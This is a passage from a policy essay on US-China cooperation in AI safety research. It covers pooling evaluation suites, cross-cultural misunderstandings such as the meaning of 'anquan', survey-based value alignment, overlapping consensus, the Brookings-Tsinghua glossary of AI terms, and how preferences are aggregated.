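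Joint work on methods would not settle what the censorship score means, because the same answer can fail one country's test and pass the other's. An American official sees a model that repeats the party's position on Taiwan as a source of propaganda, while a Chinese regulator may see a model that refuses to repeat it as a threat to ideological security, one of the risks in Framework 3.0. Jailbreaking and hijacking are much better subjects for comparison, because neither government wants outsiders to take over its companies' software.

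Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government seems to have published a technical reply to the 2025 report, though Chinese experts have criticized Western evaluations more generally. In July 2026 China's national vulnerability database warned of a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after the company had acknowledged hiding tracking code in it to stop others from copying its models. *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted an unnamed Beijing security expert who accused Western governments of "politicized double standards" on AI security. The complaint doesn't refute any of CAISI's figures. Still, CAISI and the Chinese database are both government bodies that found a security problem in a rival's product, and people on the other side could easily dismiss either finding as politics.

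At the same seminar, Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist of the Chinese security company 360, called for a single international system of benchmarks whose results countries would recognize. This would help with jailbreaking tests, since two institutes could run the same prompts on the same weights and compare the results. If an institute in Singapore also got 94% for R1-0528, it would be hard to attribute the figure to American bias.

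Users could rely less on foreign governments if developers published more about their own tests. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers publish safety evaluation results. Some of the other five may test their models and keep the results private. Published results need enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. A claim that a model refused 98% of harmful requests means little unless the company says what the requests were, what language they were in, and whether anyone tried to trick the model.

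### What pooled tests could find

Like separate research programmes, a Chinese and an American test suite add most to each other when they have different blind spots. To illustrate how much they could add, take a model with 100 serious failures and two test suites that each catch 60 of them. The share that they catch together is:

share caught = 60% + 60% − share caught by both

If two suites each catch 60% of failures and their misses are independent, both catch the same 36% (0.6 × 0.6), and together they catch 84%. If they catch exactly the same failures, the total stays at 60%. If each suite catches everything the other misses, the total is 100%.

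Nobody seems to have measured the overlap between Chinese and Western test suites. It may be large for abilities such as hacking and programming, because both sides use many of the same public benchmarks. It is probably smaller for fraud or manipulation, where language and local knowledge matter more. But pooling the suites helps less if the two sides disagree about what counts as a failure. Perhaps 10 of the failures that only the Chinese suite catches are politically forbidden answers, which the Americans wouldn't count as failures.

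To measure the overlap, both sides would have to run their suites on the same model and compare lists of failures. This would also help them estimate how many failures neither suite has found. Ecologists do something similar to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, and then see how many of the next catch already have a mark:

estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) ÷ caught by both

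With 36 failures in common, the estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 36, or 100. The institutes have found 84 different failures between them, so they should expect about 16 more. But if both suites catch the same 60 failures and miss the same 40, the estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 60, or 60, and the institutes would wrongly believe that they had found everything. Agreement between two countries' tests is therefore reassuring only if the tests are really different.

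For such a comparison, both institutes could download gpt-oss or a DeepSeek model, run their own test suites on it, and exchange lists of failures, leaving out any tests too sensitive to share. Anthropic wouldn't have to open Mythos to Chinese testers. The exchange would be a modest way to act on the two governments' 2026 pledge about testing practice. It would also have some value beyond the model tested. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models are roughly eight months behind the best American ones, so a type of failure that an American institute finds this year could turn up in a Chinese model next year.

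## What cross-cultural AI ethics loses

American and Chinese evaluators can't pool all their results, because they sometimes disagree about whether a model's answer is a failure. Researchers in cross-cultural AI ethics study these disagreements. They also check whether one society's concepts fit another, and correct false beliefs about foreign views. Such beliefs might lead a government to give up on an agreement it could have reached.

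Decoupling may do more harm to cross-cultural AI ethics than to technical research. An engineer in California can download a Chinese model without knowing anyone in China, but to learn what people in Chengdu think about robots that care for the elderly, somebody has to ask them and understand their answers.

### Misunderstanding and real disagreement

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone et al., 2020) draws on a July 2019 workshop that scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions held on trust between their regions. It argues that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust compared with deep moral disagreements.

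One of their examples is China's 2017 national AI plan. By their account, the plan said that China should become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, but some English translations changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then warned that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI". Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the", and readers who know only the English can't tell that the translator made a choice.

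Western commentators also described China's social credit system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars who studied it found a patchwork of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and local corruption, in which financial institutions gave most of the scores. Several Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China also misread the West, because they tend to judge all of it by the United States and so miss how much European privacy law differs from American law.

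Researchers need foreign colleagues to catch such errors. Western researchers probably need them more, because Chinese AI researchers can usually read English while few Western ones can read Chinese. Yet some workshop participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants. Published corrections may not reach many people either. Gabbott wrote in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the 2020 paper itself had received surprisingly little attention outside academic circles.

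These examples show that misunderstandings are common, but not how much of the mistrust they cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain, for instance over the relationship between individuals and the state. Even their evidence on privacy is ambiguous. They point out that China's police ministry banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect users' data. The ban suggests that the Chinese state will restrain how companies handle data, but it is not evidence that the state will accept limits on its own handling of data.

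Some conflicts over state power are real. Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse* describes how Chinese authorities use AI in policing and the courts, and to monitor prisoners' facial expressions and emotions. Speech is another example. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions, update them monthly, and guard against a list of 31 risks that begins with violations of "core socialist values". Sample questions co-written by a key body in the drafting process treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. Someone who believes in free speech would find these rules unacceptable even if they were translated perfectly.

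*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic comparison, and it found a lot of common ground. The team read 44 government and company documents in the original languages and recorded, line by line, which risks they mentioned. American and Chinese documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. This is encouraging, particularly because the team excluded declarations written for foreign audiences. But the study used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and it relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that the US government has since rescinded. The two countries can also agree on a category of risk but disagree about particular cases, such as how AI systems should answer questions about Taiwan.

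Misunderstanding therefore probably explains more of the mistrust about accidents and weapons than of the mistrust about surveillance or speech. Governments need advice from people who know both societies well to tell whether a conflict comes from misunderstanding or from real disagreement. There will be fewer such people if students and scholars stop moving between the two societies.

### One word for safety and security

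The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns harm that an AI system may cause, while AI security concerns attacks on the system. Chinese officials also use *anquan* when they mean controlling political content. Sheehan (2024) notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the word often blurs extreme AI risks with a much broader range of issues, from hacking to censorship.

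Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives the example of a company that claims its self-driving car is safe because it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker could still install a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call both problems *anquan*, reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about attackers. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, proposes translating "security" as *anbao*, a word Chinese speakers already use for protecting people and institutions. He would leave the official names of laws and standards unchanged.

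His example is hypothetical, and he says that Chinese researchers know the difference. German also has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security, and German engineers manage to distinguish the two. The ambiguity is more dangerous for foreigners, who may not notice it, and for anyone who depends on a translation. For example, when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a Chinese report that used *anquan* for both words would not have shown the change.

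Foreigners can also read too much into the word *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed *anquan* commitments, which the English version said were about "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers on safeguards. China Media Project calls this an "imagined convergence", because ten of the signatories had contributed to the standards that put socialist values first. Both may be partly right, since a company can test the same model for help with bioweapons and for forbidden opinions.

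Context sometimes clarifies what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The phrase appeared in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biological threats, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not political speech. But he couldn't tell which threats they had in mind, because an official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy while an article in the party's newspaper stressed risks from the most advanced models.

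Context helps less when a document uses *anquan* for several things at once. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that names more than 30 *anquan* risks, including algorithmic bias and copyright infringement. The standard also has rules for answering questions about China's political system. Zhao's term *anbao* wouldn't distinguish these uses, because it separates accidents from attacks and expressing a forbidden opinion doesn't fit either category.

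*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes political content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, although newer guidance covers weapons and loss of human control more fully. A foreigner who takes *anquan* (safety or security) to mean only extreme risks, or only censorship, will therefore misjudge what Chinese regulators want. This is also becoming harder to check, because China's standards body had become less transparent by December 2025, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*.

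### Whose views researchers study

When fieldwork becomes difficult, researchers study whatever they can still reach. A team in Boston that can't interview people in China might recruit Chinese students in Boston, who are younger and better educated than most Chinese people and have chosen to live abroad. Or the team might read official documents, which are easier to get, and mistake the state's position for the society's view.

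Chinese opinion on AI risk is varied. Sheehan reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Wen Gao, who directs a major laboratory, described human-level AI as a distant possibility. Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, wanted AI research to shift urgently towards safety. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy doesn't all come from Xi Jinping and that officials don't fully control Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* notes that Western essays on advanced AI are freely accessible in China, and infers that the state has no coherent position on the subject.

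But famous scientists and readers of technology news are also a small elite. To find out what retired factory workers think, researchers would have to survey and interview them, and China's rules on personal data can make it difficult to share recorded interviews with colleagues abroad. How much of this research has been lost is hard to say, because there is no record of studies that nobody began, though the number of joint US-China articles in the social sciences was still growing a few years ago.

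People outside the richest regions are often missing from the AI ethics debate even when there is no political obstacle. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reported that 22 of the 28 countries on the AI committee of ISO, the international standards organization, were in North America, Europe or East Asia in 2020. They also cited a 2019 survey of ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues as evidence that these regions had an outsized influence on the debate. The committee's membership may well have broadened since.

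Newer research has similar gaps. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four language models with answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs in many countries. It uses 101 questions and 13 countries chosen for their widely spoken languages and large numbers of respondents. These criteria are reasonable, but the only French speakers in the sample are Canadians, and the only people from sub-Saharan Africa are English-speaking Kenyans. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are missing.

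### Asking a model instead

Some social scientists have proposed using language models as low-cost stand-ins for survey respondents, but early results were discouraging for using models instead of fieldwork to learn how people in a country would answer. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the answers of five popular models favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, although suitable prompts could make the models reproduce cultural differences. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, showed that the same model could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English.

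Recent models do better when the prompt names a country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared three American models and one Chinese model with World Values Survey results for 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. They used ten measures, such as national pride, and asked each model to estimate what share of a country's adults would choose each answer. If a model estimated that 60% would choose 1 on a ten-point scale and 40% would choose 6, its average answer would be 3 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6). The team could then compare that with the average among real respondents.

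The team then placed each country on a map with two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The models generally put countries close to their latest surveyed positions but lagged several years behind. They were worse at describing change, underestimating large shifts and reporting movement in countries that had hardly changed.

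They also rarely noticed when a society had turned back. To identify such cases, Daryani and colleagues calculated:

straightness = distance from first to last position ÷ total distance travelled

If a country moves three units towards secular values and then two back, it has travelled five units but ends one unit from where it started, so its straightness is 0.2. A country that never changes direction scores 1. At most seven of the 40 countries had clearly reversed, and 19 had paths too uncertain to classify, so the finding on reversals rests on few cases. Still, it suggests that models are least reliable where recent fieldwork would be most useful. If surveys in a country stopped, a model's information about it would become more outdated, and researchers would have no new data with which to detect the error.

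The surveys are also missing answers, especially to politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The team had to leave out at least one component of the map for nine countries. Models are therefore hardest to check on subjects such as religion and obedience in the countries where foreigners may also find it hardest to ask about them.

A model's score also depends on how researchers frame the question. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices, and tested 11 of them in Russian as well as English. Changes in framing could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. For instance, a model that scores 55% on secular values as a doctor's adviser might score 35% as a manager's. Researchers can therefore say with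 some confidence that one model is more secular than another, but a score of 55% means very little on its own.

Only three of the 14 earlier tests that Didenko and colleagues reviewed reported reliability statistics. In another benchmark they discuss, models' answers to a values questionnaire barely correlated with how the same models completed everyday situations in their own words (a median of 0.04). Survey-style tests are therefore poor evidence of how a model would advise a parent in Cairo, although they are useful for detecting a bias towards Western answers.

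### More partners or forced sides

Scholars from Africa, India, Latin America and Indigenous communities can identify values and harms that other researchers might miss, as well as fill gaps in a sample. A values map can place South Africa on two scales but has no scale for ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Someone who starts from ubuntu might object that a privacy rule protects individuals but ignores harm to a family or village. In India, an imported fairness test might check for race but miss caste, which a surname can reveal.

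Latin American critics often use the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's concept of coloniality, the survival of colonial hierarchies after independence, to ask who profits from the data that poorer countries supply. Many Māori regard their language as a treasure that belongs to the community, so one speaker's consent may not be enough for a company that wants to train a model on recordings.

Some international projects have included such work. A collection by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024) for Chatham House includes an essay by Arthur Gwagwa on why AI systems must embed the values of the historically oppressed, and one by Kathleen Siminyu on community-based AI. Gwagwa also spoke alongside speakers from Brazil and Malaysia at a forum described by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (2023). The forum was part of a series of workshops between Cambridge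 and Beijing, so a British-Chinese link helped bring in people from other countries. If such links break, scholars in third countries may lose a meeting place too.

In principle, rivalry could help these researchers, because two powers that want their support might both offer money, models and conference invitations. Indonesia shows that a country can draw on both. Gallo and colleagues found that its AI researchers collaborated more with the United States while their exchange of citations with China grew stronger. South American countries work closely with each other, which makes them less dependent on either power.

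But the six bridge countries in the same study, including France and Japan, are all wealthy, while Brazil and India moved closer only to China. The figures cover AI papers up to 2021, most of them technical, and they can't show whether an ethicist in São Paulo could choose her partners or took the only offer she had.

Research security rules can make it harder for researchers to work with partners in rival countries. Under Canada's funding rule, for example, a Brazilian researcher who accepts money from a listed Chinese institution could cause Canadian colleagues to lose their grant. The rule would probably not apply to a purely philosophical project, but it might apply to one that also builds or tests a model.

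Even researchers with two possible funders may not get to choose their own research questions. If American funders want studies of Chinese censorship and Chinese funders want studies of AI for development, a scholar in Nairobi may find neither willing to fund a study of local content moderators' working conditions.

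## Combining ethical traditions across divided research communities

Knowing what people in different societies believe doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. An AI system or an international rule may have to serve a Catholic in Manila, a party official in Beijing and an atheist in Oslo. People who try to combine ethical traditions have at least three aims, and decoupling makes some of these aims much harder to achieve than others.

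The most modest aim is a shared vocabulary, so that each side knows what the other means by "control" or "transparency". The two sides don't have to like each other's definitions, and they can exchange most of them in writing. A more ambitious aim is to agree on rules while keeping different reasons for them. To do this, they have to discuss how the rules apply to particular cases, and each side needs some confidence that the other will follow them. The most ambitious aim is a single ethical theory that everyone accepts, which would take long and frank argument, probably over generations, among people willing to give up beliefs they care about.

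### Agreeing on rules for different reasons

Rivals can do without a common theory if they can agree on rules. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) explained how this might work within a democracy. He started from the fact that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He thought that only an oppressive state could keep them all committed to one complete moral doctrine. He therefore proposed a limited set of principles for political institutions that people with opposing doctrines could each support from within their own. He called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

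His model case has three groups of citizens. One supports basic liberties because its faith teaches toleration, and another because it follows the philosophy of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill. The third relies on no wider doctrine, but believes that political values such as fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three hold the same principles for moral reasons, though they start from different premises.

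Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that people keep only while it suits their interests. His typical example is a treaty between two rival states. He distinguishes the two by whether they would survive a change in the balance of power. In the sixteenth century, both Catholics and Protestants believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once one side became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, each group would keep to the principles even if it became strong enough to ignore them.

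The idea doesn't transfer directly to the United States and China, because Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies whose citizens share a tradition of democratic thought, and he left relations between states for later. But two of his points also apply to rivals. He thought a modus vivendi could slowly become a consensus, because most people's moral views are loose enough to accommodate a new principle, and because people come to trust those who visibly keep their side of a bargain. He also considered an agreement on principles worthless without agreed rules for assessing evidence. If two governments promise to keep AI under human control but reject each other's tests, neither can show the other that it is keeping the promise. Decoupling makes it harder to build trust and to agree on tests, since the two sides see less of each other's conduct and develop fewer methods together.

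The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more interested in agreement on particular cases. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he observes that people can want to protect endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, value stable ecosystems, or think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can pass a law without deciding who is right. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

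Such agreements can be incomplete at different levels of generality. People may accept a general principle, such as that murder is wrong, but disagree about whether it covers abortion. They may accept a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, but disagree about both its foundation and whether it allows affirmative action. Sunstein focuses on agreement about particular outcomes, supported by modest reasons that don't depend on any grand theory. He notes that Rawls was more interested in the opposite case, where people agree on an abstraction but disagree about particulars.

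One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by what offenders deserve, and others to choose the sentences that would best deter crime. The commissioners couldn't agree on a ranking and had no detailed evidence on deterrence, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. This let them finish the guidelines, but Sunstein admits that past sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice. AI rules could go wrong in the same way. Two governments might find it easy to adopt whatever safety tests most companies already run, even if those tests are poor.

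Researchers have applied both ideas to AI. The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in 2020 that a global overlapping consensus on the values AI systems should follow might centre on human rights. A year later, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an incompletely theorised agreement between people who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers. The two groups could support the same policies without agreeing on which problem matters more.

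### Human control from three starting points

The rule that humans should keep control of AI is a good test case for combining ethical traditions, because people from very different traditions could accept it. The philosopher James Griffin argued that human rights protect our ability to choose and pursue our own idea of a worthwhile life. If an AI system decides who gets parole and no human can hear an appeal, prisoners lose some of that ability. On this view, human control protects the people AI affects.

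A Confucian might care more about the duties of those in charge. In the *Mencius*, a classic Confucian text, the philosopher Mencius tells a king that blaming starvation on a bad harvest is like stabbing a man to death and blaming the weapon. An official who blames an algorithm for a wrongful arrest is open to the same criticism. On this view, human control matters because it keeps responsibility with the people who hold authority.

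The philosopher Thaddeus Metz developed a moral theory from the southern African ethic of ubuntu. In his account, people have dignity because they are capable of community, which means identifying with others and caring about how their lives go. Someone who accepts this might argue that a person rather than an AI system should decide how to punish a young offender, because the decision can break or mend relationships and an AI system can't be a member of the community.

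Each of these is only one position in a tradition with plenty of disagreement. But all three support a ban on letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon on its own, and their adherents could sign it without giving up anything important.

A rights theorist, a Confucian and a supporter of ubuntu could easily disagree about a hospital patient who wants an AI system to choose her treatment without consulting a doctor. The rights theorist may say that the choice is hers, so she can give up human control. The Confucian may reply that her consent doesn't relieve the doctor of responsibility. The supporter of ubuntu may object that her family has no part in the decision. All three would sign a treaty with the words "humans must control medical AI", but it wouldn't settle whether this patient can give up that control.

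The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons is more specific, since it covers only the decision to use them, but it still leaves cases open. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, want the two countries to extend the principle to other strategic weapons, but acknowledge that this would first require defining which ones. They also consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Without such a ban, an AI system might warn a president of an incoming attack and recommend a response when the president has only five minutes to decide. The president would formally be in control, but might have no time to check the warning.

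The nuclear agreement may well be a modus vivendi by Rawls's test, because nobody knows whether either country would keep to it after gaining a decisive military advantage. That makes it less secure, but it can prevent a disaster in the meantime.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary

People often object that such agreements are only agreements on words. The best evidence on this comes from a glossary project, part of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. To make AI terms clearer, experts at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) each wrote their own definitions, and neither side had to accept the other's.

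Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) appeared that August. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more, "loss of control", in January 2026. The first Chinese part is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), and two shorter reports followed. Both teams drew partly on government documents, but the American team stresses that its definitions aren't official. The table compares three of the entries in shortened form.

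| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Trained operators make informed, conscious decisions about a tested weapon and know enough to ensure that its use is lawful | A human confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike |
| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system | A system doesn't operate as humans intended, or humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
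| Transparency | How much information about an AI system is available to the people who interact with it | Humans can clearly understand how a system works and decides, without harm to national interests |

The American and Chinese definitions of meaningful human control can classify the same strike differently, even though they look similar. Suppose a trained crew fires a well-tested missile into an area where they know that every radar belongs to the enemy, and the missile then picks which radar to hit. This probably counts as human control under the American definition, because the crew made an informed and lawful decision, but probably not under the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the target before the strike. Conversely, an officer who approves a target on a screen every two seconds confirms each strike, as the Chinese definition requires, but can hardly know enough about any of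 them to meet the American standard.

The Chinese team also notes that "meaningful human control" isn't an official military term, and relies on a Chinese government paper that separates acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, operates without any human intervention, can't be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human prediction. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, adding an off switch would take it out of that category. The American glossary calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. A treaty banning "autonomous weapons" could therefore cover many systems under the American definition but almost none under the Chinese criteria.

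Chinese and American experts may mean different things by "loss of control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese publications had no established definition of the term for AI, and offers one that includes cases where extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An American expert would probably call this misuse, because the developer can still direct the system and switch it off. If the two governments agreed to warn each other about every loss of control, China might report a chatbot that helped a terrorist, while the United States might not.

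Some of the confusion arises between researchers who speak the same language, and a glossary can help them too. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even researchers who write extensively about loss of control don't first establish what control is. They propose defining it in terms of setting and achieving goals. The American glossary's definition of "existential risk" covers events that permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population or immediately make half of global infrastructure unusable, even temporarily. Many AI safety researchers reserve the term for human extinction or something comparably permanent.

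Comparisons of official documents can miss such differences. When Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents, two of them independently graded the overlap on each topic and resolved disagreements through discussion, but they didn't calculate how often their first grades matched. The team found strong overlap on transparency towards users, because both countries want developers to disclose information about their models. But the glossaries suggest that this agreement is limited, since the Chinese definition makes an exception for national interests. Officials in both countries could demand transparency and then disagree about a model whose training data would embarrass the government. American officials might also keep such data secret, but they would need a justification from outside the definition.

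Hidden disagreement is more dangerous between rival countries than within one. Sunstein points out that legislators often agree on a vague word such as "reasonable" and leave the details to others. This works because a regulator or judge eventually decides what the word means. No court has that authority over the United States and China, so each government would interpret a term such as "human control" for itself and might accuse the other of cheating. Rivals therefore have more reason than legislators to settle important cases in advance.

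The glossary helps negotiators locate these disagreements but doesn't settle them. China Focus argues that it lets the two systems communicate accurately without harmonising their policies. That seems right, though few officials may be using it. According to the same essay, no mechanism carries the definitions into NIST's work on standards.

### Several sets of values in one model

Engineers face a similar problem when people in different countries use the same AI model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which a model can reflect several sets of values:

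- An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
- A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular viewpoint when someone asks it to.
- A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose 70% of people in a country think an AI agent should always ask before spending its owner's money, and 30% think it may make small purchases without asking. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain both positions. A steerable model would answer as a cautious or a relaxed owner, depending on its instructions. A distributional model would answer "always ask" in about 70% of conversations.

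Distributional models are useful for simulating a survey, but an agent that asked permission at random in 70% of cases would be absurd. Steerable models suit personal advice, but a user could steer one towards cruelty, so developers still need limits that apply to everyone. Overton pluralism seems the fairest for political questions, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a Chinese regulator and an American professor would often disagree.

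One way to build such models is Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method that combines a general model with smaller models that represent particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method needs another model to summarise the smaller models' contributions, and instead trains a single small model to give several perspectives. The single model is simpler, but the modular design may suit divided research communities better. A team in Nairobi could train a community model on interviews that it isn't allowed to send abroad, and share only the model. The team would still have to check that the model doesn't reveal private details from the interviews, and that the summary doesn't drop views that the designers find strange.

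All of these methods need data on what people want. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used survey benchmarks for distributional alignment: OpinionsQA, which covers American opinion, and GlobalOpinionsQA, which uses surveys from many countries. Surveys record people's answers to general questions, which may not match what they want from a chatbot. The PRISM dataset, released in 2024, measures this more directly, because 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to AI models and rated the answers. However, an average of 20 people per country is too few to represent a country's population.

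A model trained on good data may still not have learned the right values, because it may give acceptable answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well language models follow the decision policies of different organizations. It measured both whether a model reached the right decision and whether it followed the process the organization wanted. In one of the areas tested, models that differed greatly in how well they followed that process were about equally accurate.

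The study concerns organizations, but the same thing could happen with national values. Two models might both refuse to help an employer read workers' private messages, one to protect privacy and the other because such requests are usually illegal. In a country where the practice is legal, the second model might help. Incompletely theorised agreements have the same problem. When models agree on tested cases, that is weak evidence that they will agree on new ones, so testers need to vary the cases and examine the reasons behind the answers.

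### What an average hides

Developers who want one rule for everybody have to combine people's preferences somehow, and the method can decide the result. In this invented example, two groups of equal size vote on two rules for an AI system:

| | Group A approves | Group B approves | Average | Lower approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 40% |
| Rule Y | 65% | 60% | 62.5% | 60% |

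A developer who goes by the average will choose X. One who wants the less satisfied group to be as satisfied as possible will choose Y, which also has a majority in both groups. The two developers disagree about whether strong support in one group can make up for weak support in another, and they can't resolve that by checking the arithmetic or collecting more data.

The sizes of the groups matter too. If *a* is group A's share of all participants, from 0 to 1, the averages in percent are:

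X = 95*a* + 40(1 − *a*)  
Y = 65*a* + 60(1 − *a*)

The two are equal when *a* is 0.4, so X has the higher average whenever group A makes up more than 40% of the participants. If researchers can easily recruit Americans but hardly anyone in China, group A might make up 80% of their participants. X would then lead by 84% to 64%, even though neither population's opinions have changed. Weighting the answers can correct for the imbalance, as long as the few participants from group B are typical of it.

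Looking only at the less satisfied group can also produce bad results. A rule Z with 41% approval in both groups would beat X by one percentage point on this measure, although most people in both groups reject it. A developer could avoid this by considering only rules with majority approval in every group and then choosing the one with the highest average approval. In this example, that leaves only Y. But with ten groups there may be no such rule, and someone still has to decide what counts as a group. If all of China is one group, Uyghurs and Tibetans will hardly affect the result.

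Teams from rival countries should agree on how to combine the data before they collect it. If an American and a Chinese team saw the results first, each could pick the method that favours its own side.

### What separate teams can do

Separate teams can write definitions, run surveys, and build tests of whether a model represents their own community well. They need a shared protocol to make their results comparable. For a survey, this would include which questions to ask, how to recruit participants, and what to do about missing answers. Each team could then collect data in its own country and exchange anonymized results.

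The glossary shows that limited contact can be enough to define terms, but that the work is slow. The first edition came almost five years after the dialogue began. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The terminology group held its first meeting by video, so not all of this work requires travel.

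Agreeing on rules takes more conversation, though teams can reduce the amount by working separately first. Two teams could write 50 short cases about human control, such as the missile and the hospital patient, and separately judge whether a human has enough control in each. If they agree on 38, they can spend their meeting on the other 12. They should also compare their reasons for a few of the 38, in case they agreed by accident. A team might have approved the missile because it trusts the crew, or because it misread the case and thought a human picked the radar.

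People probably need to meet, or at least talk for a long time, to discuss the disputed cases. The other team can learn from a written answer that a Chinese expert rejects the missile, but not whether she would accept a slower one, or one with a human observer or an off switch, and she may not know herself until someone asks. People are also more likely to admit doubts about their government's position in a private conversation than in a document with their name on it.

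Researchers need similar contact to decide which answers an Overton-pluralistic model should treat as reasonable, and to agree on what evidence would show that a country is keeping its promises. If they can't meet, they can still publish their cases and disagreements for others to build on. The lack of a shared ethical theory is a poor reason to delay this work, because philosophers within one country haven't agreed on one either. But theory is still useful when a new technology raises a case nobody anticipated. Philosophers who know only their own tradition will find it harder to predict how people from other traditions will judge such a case.

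## Security risks of joint safety research and how to sort topics by them

Researchers need frank conversations to settle hard cases, but security officials worry about this kind of contact. If a Chinese and an American engineer discuss why a safeguard failed, each may learn something that helps build a stronger model or attack someone else's. The best argument for restricting such contact is that a country cannot take back a method once the other has learned it, whereas the two can later restart a project they cancelled.

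### The dispute over distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any files. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains that companies also use it legitimately, for instance to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

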